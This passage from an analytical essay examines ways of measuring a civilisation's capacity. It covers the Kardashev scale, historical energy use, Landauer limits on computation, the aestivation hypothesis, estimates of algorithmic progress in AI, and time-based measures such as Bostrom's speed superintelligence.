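where *P* is power in watts. For humanity's 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts in 2025, the logarithm is 13.28, so K = 7.28/10 = 0.73. Doubling the world's energy supply would add only 0.03.

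The meaning of Type I has changed since 1964, when Kardashev defined it by humanity's level at the time. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, complains that many writers nonetheless describe humanity as falling short of it. In popular versions, a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that strikes its planet, and in the physicist Michio Kaku's version it may also control earthquakes and the weather. The earliest example of the sunlight definition that Gurses cites dates from 1994. Humanity's energy use is now nearly five times Kardashev's figure for Type I, about one five-hundredth of Sagan's, and about one nine-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

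Forecasts of when humanity will reach Type I depend heavily on the definition. If energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, it would reach Sagan's threshold in about 275 years and match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400. Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, predict that humanity will reach Type I around 2271, but their simulations give reason to doubt that date. With nuclear power growing by 1.57% a year, humanity reaches a threshold of 10<sup>16</sup> watts in 2636 and a threshold twenty times higher in 2271, even though a growing supply has to pass the lower threshold first. Jiang and Das explain that average growth is faster in the second case, so the two dates come from different assumptions about growth and can't show how much the threshold matters.

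A civilisation confined to one planet might not want to reach Type I. By Gurses's figures, the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight. If nuclear reactors added 10<sup>16</sup> watts, the planet would have to shed about 8% more heat, which would require it to be roughly five degrees warmer. Solar panels would avoid most of this warming if they used only sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

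Type II is also ambiguous because, as Nielsen points out, Kardashev defined it both by a fixed number of watts and by the output of a civilisation's "own star", and stars vary enormously in output. A civilisation that captured all the energy from a star with 1% of the Sun's output would have K = 1.86, while one that captured all of the Sun's would have K = 2.06. Most stars in our galaxy are dimmer than the Sun, so Ćirković advises against taking the wattages literally. He treats each type as a sign of what a civilisation has achieved in its own surroundings. That is a reasonable way to judge technological skill, but a fixed number of watts is a better measure of capacity, because the civilisation around the dimmer star has less energy to use.

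### Five thousand years of energy use

Gurses has assembled estimates of humanity's power use back to about 3200 BCE, around when writing first appeared. They include food and animal feed, because human and animal muscles did most physical work until recently. This makes his 2025 figure slightly higher than the one above.

| Year | Power (watts) | K | Range of K from published estimates | Average doubling time since the previous row |
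|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3200 BCE | 1.1 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.40 | 0.35–0.42 | – |
| 1 CE | 8.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 0.49 | 0.47–0.52 | about 1,100 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.62 | 0.62–0.63 | about 450 years |
| 2025 | 2.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.73 | – | about 34 years |

K rose by 0.09 in the 3,200 years before 1 CE and by 0.11 in the 125 years after 1900. The second rise was about thirty times as fast, which is easy to miss from the index alone. The logarithm also makes the early estimates look more precise than they are. The upper end of the range for 3200 BCE is five times the lower end in watts, though the range seems narrow in K.

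Much of the growth in the total came from population growth. In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris instead estimated energy capture per person in the most developed parts of the West and the East, as part of an index of social development. His figures for the West are about 4,000 kilocalories a day (190 watts) in 14,000 BCE, 31,000 (1,500 watts) in 1 CE, 38,000 (1,800 watts) in 1800 and 230,000 (11,000 watts) in 2000. On his estimates, energy capture per person rose by less than a quarter between 1 CE and 1800, then increased about sixfold by 2000.

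Morris's figures are hard to reconcile with Gurses's. If about 250 million people were alive in 1 CE, Gurses's total works out to around 350 watts per person, less than a quarter of Morris's figure for the Roman world. The gap arises partly because Morris chose the leading region and counts the energy in raw materials and buildings, as well as food and fuel. Either series can show how energy use changed over time, but combining a figure from one with a figure from the other could suggest a rise or a collapse that never happened.

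### Coal and the limits of land

The sharpest turn in these series comes with industrialisation. In a VoxEU column, the historian E. A. Wrigley explains it as an escape from the limits of land. Earlier economies got nearly all their energy from plants. Crops fed workers, fodder fed draught animals, and wood provided heat for cooking and smelting. Photosynthesis captures less than 0.5% of the sunlight that falls on plants, and land used for wool can't also grow wheat. To produce more, people had to farm poorer land or work the same land harder, and both brought diminishing returns. Adam Smith and David Ricardo concluded that growth would eventually stop. Wrigley notes that making as much iron with charcoal as Britain made with coal in the mid-19th century would have meant covering the whole country with trees.

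Coal got round this limit because it holds the energy of plants that grew over a vast span of time, so a country could use far more energy than its fields and forests produced each year. Coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half by the first decade of the 18th century, and 92% by the 1850s. Total energy use rose 28-fold over those three centuries. Dividing Wrigley's totals by the population of England alone, which slightly overstates the result, gives a rise from about 700 watts per person to about 3,500.

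The English figures also show a weakness in energy as a measure. Coal use per person rose steadily, doubling about every fifty years, with no jump when the steam engine arrived. Until the early 18th century, coal could replace wood for heating a house or boiling brine, but it couldn't drive a machine. The steam engine turned heat into motion, which let coal power machines in mining, manufacturing and transport. A joule of heat and a joule of motion count the same in the totals, so this new ability doesn't show up in them.

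Economists and historians also disagree about whether energy causes growth or merely follows it. Robert Solow argued in 1974 that an economy could in principle progress without natural resources. Those who share his view point out that the energy sector usually makes up less than 10% of a modern economy, and they expect energy supply to follow the demand that new knowledge creates. Kander and colleagues reply that energy matters so much partly because it is cheap. In most places before industrialisation, most economic activity went into obtaining food, fodder and firewood. Once energy took less effort to obtain, people could put labour and capital into other things.

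The reply explains convincingly why energy's share of spending is a poor guide to its importance. If fuel supplies failed, the loss would be far greater than 10% of output, because factories, lorries and hospitals all depend on fuel. But this shows only that energy is necessary. A country with plenty of coal but no engineers still couldn't build a railway.

### Waste, thrift and purpose

The anthropologist Leslie White tried to account for skill as well as energy. In 1943 he argued that culture advances as people harness more energy per head each year, or as they use it more efficiently. He multiplied the two, so doubling either one doubles the result. His formula, now called White's law, handles the earlier example of the family with efficient lamps better than K does, because it counts the family's gain in efficiency as well as its lower energy use.

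White measured cultural advance by the goods and services that people produce to meet their needs. If efficiency means the amount of goods and services obtained from each unit of energy, then energy multiplied by efficiency is by definition the amount produced. White's law is therefore more useful for dividing growth into two parts, energy use and efficiency, than for explaining what causes it.

K includes only the first part, so it counts waste as capacity. The same effect appears in official statistics. Suppose a coal plant turns 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity, and a country replaces it with a wind farm that delivers the same amount of electricity. The coal plant used 2.6 joules of fuel for each joule of electricity, but the accounts that Gurses uses record wind power at its output, so each joule of electricity now counts as one joule. The energy use recorded for this electricity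 falls by 62%, although people can run the same machines as before.

Energy figures also can't distinguish a civilisation that uses little because it can't get more from one that doesn't want more. They record what a civilisation uses, which is at best a lower limit on the energy it could command. That limit may greatly understate how destructive its weapons are. The largest nuclear bomb ever tested released about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules, enough to destroy a city in seconds. But K records average power, and the bomb's energy spread over a year is less than 0.04% of humanity's present power, too little to change K to two decimal places.

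Energy totals also don't show what the energy was used for, since a litre of diesel counts the same in an ambulance as in a tank. Dobruskin (2021), in *Thermodynamics approach to near future of civilization*, raises a similar objection to measuring human activity by information. A page of tabloid text and a page with the Ten Commandments can contain about the same number of bits, yet one has influenced societies for millennia and the other probably has no influence. Dobruskin concludes that energy is the only workable measure of human activity at present. But printing the two pages takes about the same amount of energy, so the example is an equally strong objection to measuring by energy. Still, better statistics exist for energy than for information, which is a practical reason to prefer energy.

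### Counting useful work

One repair is to count *useful work* instead of *primary energy*. Primary energy is what people take from nature, such as the heat in coal. Useful work, in the broad sense, is the motion, heat or light that machines deliver. American power stations around 1950 turned about 24% of their fuel's energy into electricity, and the wires lost some 13% of that, so about 21 of every 100 joules in the coal reached the customer. With the 38% efficiency and 6.5% losses that Gurses assumes for 2025, the same coal delivers about 36 joules, or 70% more. If the customer also switches to a lamp that gives ten times as much light per watt, the coal yields 17 times as much light. K doesn't change, because the primary energy is the same throughout.

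Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr estimated useful work in the United States since 1900 and found that it followed economic output much more closely than raw energy did, at least until the 1970s. Such estimates require assumptions about the efficiency of millions of engines, furnaces and lamps, so they are much harder to make for ancient societies and impossible for civilisations that astronomers might detect only by their heat.

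The scientist Axel Kleidon makes a related proposal to count only *free energy*, the part of energy that can do work. Dobruskin objects that burning fuel with zero efficiency would damage the planet as much as burning it well, so a measure of human activity should include all the energy used. This is a good argument about damage, but it is a reason to count only free energy when measuring capacity, because fuel that achieves nothing harms the climate without letting anyone do more.

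Useful work still doesn't measure what people want from energy. If a family insulates its house and needs half as much heat to keep it at 20 degrees, its heater does less useful work but the family is just as warm. Measuring warmth, light and distance travelled instead would solve this, but they have no common unit, and having a single unit was one of the main reasons to measure energy.

Another adjustment is to divide power by mass. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses this *energy rate density* as a sign of complexity, ranking systems from stars to societies. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A resting 70-kilogram adult who gives off 100 watts produces about 1.4, some 7,000 times as much. Dividing humanity's total power use by the body mass of everyone alive gives nearly 50. This measure avoids ranking a lifeless star above every civilisation on Earth, but it doesn't account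 for waste. An efficient lamp that uses a tenth of the power of an old bulb of the same weight scores only a tenth as high. Taken as a bare number, energy rate density would also rank a burning match thousands of times higher than a human brain.

### Does saved energy get used again?

Defenders of raw energy use as a measure can reply that if people use the energy they save to do more, energy use will still rise along with capacity, and the neglect of efficiency will matter less. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more economical steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Economists call this the rebound effect.

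Lighting fits the pattern. Kander and colleagues cite an estimate that the average Briton uses 6,500 times as much artificial light as in 1800. Even if lamps had become a thousand times more efficient, each person would still use more than six times as much energy for light. Better lamps may not have caused the whole increase, since Britons also became much richer and would have bought more light anyway.

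Efficiency gains clearly don't always lead people to use more energy. Europe's total energy use per person changed little between 1500 and 1800, though the figures for those centuries are rough. It then climbed steeply until about 1970 and stayed nearly level until 2008, while economies continued to grow. Rising imports may explain part of the levelling off, because the energy used to make imported goods is counted in the countries that produce them. A historian who relied on K would conclude that the average European's capacity had stopped growing around 1970.

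Even when people use more energy, energy figures understate how much more they can do. Suppose engines become twice as efficient and people respond by burning 50% more fuel. They now get three times as much useful work, but K rises by less than 0.02.

### Which developments show up in energy use?

Energy use is a good guide to developments that give people a new source of power or many more ways to use an old one. Coal, oil and the spread of electricity all appear clearly in the record of energy use. Farming does too, because cropland can feed many more people and working animals, even if each person eats no better. If a civilisation built collectors around its star, the increase in its energy use would be unmistakable.

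A development that lets people do more with the same energy may barely change K. Vaccination can end a disease using only the energy needed to make and deliver small doses. Writing, double-entry bookkeeping and better laws need very little energy, and can affect K only through what people later build with their help. Computing is the most extreme case. Data centres, counted as a separate civilisation, would have K = 0.51, about the level of all humanity in the early Middle Ages, but removing them would lower humanity's K by only 0.0003.

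## What changes when operations are counted instead of energy?

A civilisation's power and the energy it spends on each operation together determine how many operations it can perform:

operations per second = power ÷ energy per operation

A computer that draws 100 watts and uses 10<sup>−12</sup> joules for each operation performs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Doubling the power or halving the energy per operation would double that rate, but only doubling the power would raise the Kardashev index K.

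### The least energy an operation can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information has a minimum cost. Suppose a memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a machine resets it to 0. The cell could have been in either of two states and is now certainly in one, so its disorder, or entropy, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so at least as much must appear somewhere else, usually as heat in the surroundings. The least heat per bit, now called the Landauer limit, is

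*E* = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one watt can pay for at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures a second. Physicists have tested the limit by pushing a microscopic bead into one of two wells. The slower they pushed, the closer the heat came to Landauer's figure.

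The limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. It can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to its starting state. This method, called *reversible computing*, has no minimum energy per step, but it needs extra memory and works slowly. Any real machine also makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

### A scale for control over matter

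Gurses applies the same reasoning to matter in general. He counts *control operations*, each of which sets one two-valued property of matter to a specified value, regardless of its previous value. A logic gate that overwrites its output performs one operation. A ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in cells, selects one of 20 amino acids at each step, which counts as log<sub>2</sub> 20 = 4.32 operations. Heating a house or launching a rocket does not in itself count as a control operation, because it changes matter without setting it to specified values.

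To combine efficiency with power, Gurses defines an efficiency index:

B = (1/10) log<sub>10</sub>(*ε*<sub>0</sub>/*ε*)

Here *ε* is the energy per operation and *ε*<sub>0</sub> is 2.61 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, the Landauer limit at 2.725 K, which is the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. B is zero at this limit and falls by 0.1 for each tenfold increase in *ε*. K rises by 0.1 for each tenfold increase in power, so K + B measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many operations per second a civilisation could perform using all its power.

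For example, a modern logic gate uses about 6.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> joules each time it switches. Delivering a joule of electricity takes about 2.3 joules of primary energy, so each switch takes 1.5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules of primary energy and B is −0.78. Humanity's K is 0.73, so K + B = −0.05. If all the world's energy went to logic gates, they would switch a total of 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> times a second.

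Astronomers could work out K for a distant civilisation from its waste heat, but not B, because they couldn't tell from the heat how many operations the civilisation had performed with that power.

### Does it help to work on smaller things?

In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that runs in the opposite direction from Kardashev's, ranking civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. A Type I-minus civilisation can manipulate objects about the size of its members. The next levels add genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles, and the last, Type Omega-minus, adds the structure of space and time.

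Authors disagree about humanity's place on this scale. Barrow thought humanity had only just entered the level of atoms, Type IV-minus. Ćirković put it at about Type II-minus, the level of genes. Gurses puts it at Type VI-minus, the level of elementary particles, because physicists can set the spin of a single electron in a laboratory. The placement depends heavily on whether one laboratory success is enough to reach a level.

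Barrow argued that civilisations would look inwards because manipulating small things had taken fewer resources. But Gurses finds that the minimum energy needed to reset a random bit is the same at every level. A lever that could be up or down and an electron whose spin could be up or down both have two possible states, so resetting either one removes the same entropy and has the same minimum energy, known as the Landauer limit.

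Some operations on smaller things need more energy, because confining a particle to a smaller space takes more energy. In Gurses's model, adding a proton or neutron to a nucleus takes 3.3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> joules, about a hundred billion times *ε*<sub>0</sub>. A Type II civilisation that used all its power this way would perform 3.0 × 10<sup>37</sup> operations a second. A Type I civilisation at the Landauer limit for 2.725 K would perform 3.8 × 10<sup>38</sup>, over ten times as many with a ten-billionth of the power.

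Shrinking devices has still saved a great deal of energy in practice, because real devices started far above the minimum. The energy per logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, and Gurses attributes 4.4 to 5.4 of those to making transistors smaller. The rest came from replacing vacuum tubes with early transistors, which shrank the switch but also changed how it worked.

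### From ENIAC to El Capitan

To see whether power or efficiency contributed more, Gurses compares two machines, counting each bit of a result as one operation. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew 150 kilowatts and added 5,000 pairs of ten-digit numbers a second. A ten-digit result contains about 33 bits, so each operation took 0.9 joules. El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the world rankings through 2025, draws 29.7 megawatts and performs 1.81 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation. After adding the losses in generating and delivering electricity, he asks how many operations the world's power could have supported in each year.

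| | 1950, with ENIAC | 2025, with El Capitan | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| World power (watts) | 3.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.8 orders of magnitude |
| Primary energy per operation (joules) | 3.2 | 5.9 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 12.7 orders of magnitude |
| Operations per second | 1.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 13.5 orders of magnitude |

Efficiency gains account for 12.7 of the 13.5 orders of magnitude, or about 94% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The growth in power alone would have multiplied the number of operations by six, and the gain in efficiency alone by about five trillion. Efficiency's share depends little on what counts as an operation, since it is 94% to 95% whether one compares single additions or single switching events.

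The choice of 1950 matters more. An operation had taken between 2 and 12 joules from the abacus onwards, so before electronic computers most of the growth in operations came from using more power. ENIAC used more energy per operation than the Comptometer, a key-driven desk calculator that needed 2.2 joules in 1913. ENIAC's advantage was speed, which energy per operation doesn't measure. The large savings came later, as computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years until 2009. Since 2000 the doubling time has been nearer 2.6 years.

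Efficiency also has more room to grow than power. Raising humanity's power to Type I, in Sagan's sense of 10<sup>16</sup> watts, would multiply it by about 500 and add 0.27 to K + B with present gates. Improving gates to the Landauer limit at room temperature would multiply efficiency by about 500,000 and add 0.57.

Gurses's count ignores the speed and number of devices, and a gate at the limit might not be of much use. Gates near the limit generally have to switch slowly, so a civilisation would need more of them to finish the same work in the same time. He therefore also considers a more cautious target of about 100 times the limit. A gate with an energy barrier that high could switch ten trillion times a second for about 15 billion years with roughly one error from heat. Reaching this target would add 0.37, which is still more than reaching Type I would add.

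Neither prospect is close. In the semiconductor industry's roadmap, the energy per switching event falls from 0.65 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules) in 2023 to 0.33 from 2033 onward. That would add about 0.03 to B in ten years. If world power kept growing at its recent rate, it would add about 0.01 to K over the same period.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation could also save energy by releasing its heat at a lower temperature. Doing so at 2.7 K instead of 300 K could raise B by up to 0.20. But cold surfaces radiate very little. By Gurses's figures, a Type II civilisation radiating at 3 K would need a sphere with a radius about 15,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

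Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation could do far more computation with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool. As the universe expands, the background radiation will fall to roughly 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K in about 1.4 trillion years, where faint radiation from the cosmic horizon sets a floor. A joule could then erase about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it can today. They suggest that old civilisations may be storing their energy until then, which would explain why astronomers haven't seen any. They call this *aestivation*, after the summer dormancy of some animals.

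Their argument for waiting assumes that more computation would help with nearly any goal. Reversible computing doesn't remove the reason to wait, because a civilisation must still erase errors and will eventually run out of energy to do so. A civilisation that can switch itself off won't experience the delay, so even an impatient one might accept it. But it would have to stop its members from spending the energy early and keep rivals away from its stores.

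The factor of 10<sup>30</sup> is an extreme case. Below about 10<sup>−8</sup> K, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. Sandberg and colleagues treat this temperature as a more realistic point at which to start computing. The universe will reach it in around 270 billion years, and a joule would then erase about 270 million times as many bits as at today's background temperature.

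*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) replies that the argument assumes a civilisation must put its entropy into the background radiation, when today's universe has many other places to put it. Any system that isn't yet as disordered as its energy allows can absorb more entropy, and each bit of its remaining order can be used to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

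Suppose a civilisation has a kilogram of water at 87 °C and another at 7 °C. An ideal engine running on the temperature difference could erase about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits before both reached 47 °C. The number would be the same today or in a trillion years, because none of the heat goes into the sky. Waiting gains nothing until the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference.

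After that, Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting would allow more erasures. The only temperature difference left is between the sky and everything else, and the number of erasures it allows is roughly inversely proportional to the sky's final temperature. A civilisation that instead used each small difference as soon as it appeared could perform almost no erasures. Halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps but cuts the erasures in each to a quarter, so the total shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller. They add that their model of an expanding universe is crude, and that a better one might remove even this reason to wait.

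The rebuttal seems right about the present. Sandberg and colleagues had recognised that ordered matter could be used instead of energy to erase information, but they expected a civilisation to have to do work to make it unless it found some naturally. Bennett and colleagues point out that vast amounts occur naturally. By their argument, an ambitious civilisation has reason to take control of matter early, before stars and other natural processes waste its order.

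Energy isn't the most basic limit on operations. Gurses gives a more general version of the opening identity, which states that operations per second cannot exceed the rate at which a civilisation gets rid of entropy, divided by *k*<sub>B</sub> ln 2. Power divided by the Landauer limit is the special case where all the entropy leaves as heat. In that case, with heat radiated into today's sky, K + B cannot exceed K for operations that reset random bits. If a civilisation had another place to put its entropy, its K + B could exceed K.

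### The share of power that goes to computing

Unlike Gurses's scale, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, by Sachin Sharma, includes the share of power that people actually set aside for computing:

computing capacity = share given to computing × power × operations per joule

Using all of the world's power for computing, at the assumed 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, would give the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second mentioned earlier. Sharma estimates that machine learning had between 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second available in 2024, so this maximum was roughly 1,800 to 11,000 times larger.

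Sharma attributes the gap between the actual figure and the maximum to allocation rather than physics, and his method makes that conclusion almost inevitable. He uses the same number of operations per joule for both figures, so efficiency cannot explain any of the difference. The gap consists entirely of power that goes to other uses, data-centre overheads such as cooling, and computing that isn't machine learning. If he had calculated the maximum for devices at the Landauer limit, most of the gap would have come from inefficient hardware.

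Sharma's own figures also show that allocation isn't always the main constraint. If ten billion people gave all their energy to computers, they would have at most two billion brain equivalents, or one for every five people. Giving each person one would require better hardware or more power. At ten times the present efficiency, half the world's energy would be enough, and at a hundred times, 5% would. He accepts that either energy or efficiency could become the constraint over the next decade.

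He also describes a path that would clearly run into a physical limit. If the computing used in the largest AI training runs grew tenfold a year from 2026 to 2035, while the energy for them grew 100 to 1,000 times over the whole period, efficiency would have to reach 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Each arithmetic operation erases many bits, so ordinary computers at room temperature would have to run close to the Landauer limit or beyond it.

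The two scales give different totals for humanity even when both assume that all power goes to computing. With El Capitan's efficiency, Gurses's method gives about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations a second, one-fortieth of Sharma's figure. Most of the difference arises because Sharma assumes AI chips, which do more operations per joule by using shorter, less precise numbers. Another factor of 2.3 arises because he multiplies primary energy by an efficiency measured per joule of electricity, ignoring losses in power stations and wires. Including those losses would lower his estimate to under 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second.

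### Counting the devices that exist

In *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) measured the capacity people had actually built by tracking 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to mobile phones, between 1986 and 2007. By 2007, general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions a second, a capacity that had grown by 58% a year. Storage capacity had grown by 23% a year to 2.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> bytes. People communicated almost 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes in 2007, nearly all of it by broadcasting, which had grown by only 6% a year.

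At that rate, computing grew about 15,000-fold over these 21 years. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would have increased by about 60%, adding only 0.02 to K. The period therefore looks revolutionary only when operations are counted.

Hilbert and López measured computing, storage and communication separately because communication moves information through space, storage carries it through time, and computing transforms it. To compare books with films, they counted bits after the best available compression, so that a poorly compressed film wouldn't count for more. Their figures for storage and computing describe what the installed devices could do, but their figure for communication describes what people actually sent or received, so dividing storage by communication, which gives 16% for 2007, compares capacity with actual use.

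*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012) revises the figures slightly and also covers chips built for particular tasks. With these chips included, the world's computing capacity rose from 7.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second in 1986 to about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> in 2007. General-purpose computers' share of this capacity fell from 41% to 3%, mostly because of graphics chips, which were then used to draw images on screens. Developers now train AI systems on chips of the same family, so chips that looked specialised in 2007 turned out to have much wider uses.

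### Operations that can't be swapped

Gurses warns that his four kinds of operation can't replace one another, but he takes the highest figure as the overall score. For humanity, that figure comes from ribosomes, whose work counts as construction. Bacteria that carry human-designed genes build proteins for about 10<sup>−18</sup> joules per specified bit. If all the world's energy went to these bacteria, K + B would be 0.27, compared with −0.05 for logic gates.

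Ribosomes score about 1,400 times higher than logic gates, but no number of them could forecast the weather or guide an aircraft. Even a thousandfold improvement in computers would leave humanity's overall score unchanged. It seems better to report the four figures separately and use the one that fits the question.

Gurses points out that the count also doesn't measure whether the result is useful. A random pattern and a working machine score the same if they contain the same number of specified bits.

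To make the numbers more meaningful, Sharma converts them into human brains, at 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second each. Estimates for a brain run from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, so any total in brains could be ten times too high or too low. The lowest estimates count only signals that cross the junctions between nerve cells, while higher ones add processing inside the cells' branches and slower chemical effects. On this range, the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 matched between 64 and 6,400 brains. The uncertainty matters more for deciding whether a computer could do one person's work than for comparing a planet with a galaxy. Even a computer that matched a brain's operations per second might lack suitable software.

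### Better algorithms

Software causes a deeper problem, because a better method can reach the same answer with fewer operations. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result gives the same answer, 500,500, in two operations. Someone who knows this shortcut can do far more such sums with the same number of operations. A count of operations therefore leaves out gains from better algorithms, just as a count of watts leaves out gains from more efficient lamps.

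Researchers have tried hardest to measure this effect in AI, by estimating how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Much of the evidence comes from a study by Ho and colleagues (2024) of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists it alongside an older estimate for ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead examines the cost of running finished models, and finds that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it estimates that algorithms improved about threefold a year.

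Other estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about six times a year for modern AI models. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with dangers from AI.

| Source of estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly improvement | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
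| Ho and colleagues | Training language models | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Training image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | Training modern AI models | about 6 times | – |
| MIRI | Training a model to match an existing capability | about 60 times | – |

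Summaries of this research differ accordingly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold improvement per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a three- to 60-fold improvement. Over two years, a threefold yearly improvement reduces the resources needed for a given capability by a factor of nine, and a 60-fold one reduces them by a factor of 3,600.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one concerns training, another concerns the cost of running models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

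The 60-fold figure measures how fast later developers catch up. MIRI follows the models that reach a given score with less training compute than any earlier model, fits a trend for each score, and averages the trends using weights the author chose by judgment. These developers can copy published methods and may learn from the outputs of stronger models. The figure therefore seems more relevant to how soon a capability spreads than to how fast the leading developers improve.

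All of these estimates measure algorithmic progress indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate how much of the improvement extra compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. That remainder also includes anything else that helped. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the remainder may come from better training data, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

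The gain from better algorithms also depends on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares Ho and colleagues' estimate, which implies a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, with experiments on much smaller models. With a budget of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. At 2023 levels of compute, replacing older networks called LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the measured improvement on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matches the earlier with less compute, but it has too little data to test whether the gains depend on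 scale.

One response is to multiply the number of operations by the gain from algorithms, which gives *effective compute*. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that this grows about tenfold a year through cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms combined. Effective compute is closer to what people can achieve, but unlike a count of gate switches, it depends on a reference task and a reference scale. A figure for language models, for example, does not show how well the same machines could forecast the weather.

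## In what ways is time a measure of capacity?

Operations per second include time, but only as a way of counting operations. A thousand slow computers can match the total of one fast computer, but if each step of a calculation depends on the one before, only the fast computer may finish by tomorrow. People also measure capacity by time itself: how many hours an agent has, how much it gets done in each hour, how long a task it can complete, or how quickly its output doubles. The same invention can look very different depending on which measure they use.

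### Hours to spend

Eight billion people have about 70 trillion hours a year between them. Much of that time goes to sleep and necessary work, such as producing food. An invention that shortens this work increases what people could do, even if it gives them no extra energy.

Suppose a village has 100 adults, and 80 of them have to farm to feed everyone. If a better plough doubles the food each farmer produces, 40 farmers are enough, and the number of adults free for other work triples from 20 to 60. A second doubling frees only 20 more, a rise of one third. Even a machine that did all the farming could raise the number only to 100, five times the original 20, so it would not pass a working test that required a tenfold increase in free time.

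The hours that one task takes can fall much further. In *The Cotton Industry in the Industrial Revolution* (1972), the historian Stanley Chapman gives about 50,000 hours of work for Indian hand spinners to process 100 pounds of cotton, and 135 hours for the automatic machines of 1825, a 370-fold saving. Economists have priced light in hours of labour in a similar way. But the importance of a saving also depends on how much of the day the task took up. A machine that tied shoelaces instantly would save an even larger multiple, but hardly anyone would notice because the task already takes so little time.

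Time saved by technology doesn't always become leisure. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that American housewives spent about as long on housework after appliances arrived as before, partly because families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes. The washing machine still increased a family's capacity if they could have kept their old standards and finished the housework sooner. If the neighbours would have shunned them for keeping those standards, the increase was smaller than one would expect from the machine's speed.

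Longer lives also add hours. Life expectancy at birth has risen from around 30 years in 1800 to over 70 today. Much of that gain comes from fewer children dying, so the working life of people who reach adulthood has grown by a smaller factor.

### Thinking faster

An agent can also fit more into each hour. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a *speed superintelligence*, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a computer emulation of a human brain. If it ran 10,000 times faster than the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If it ran a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

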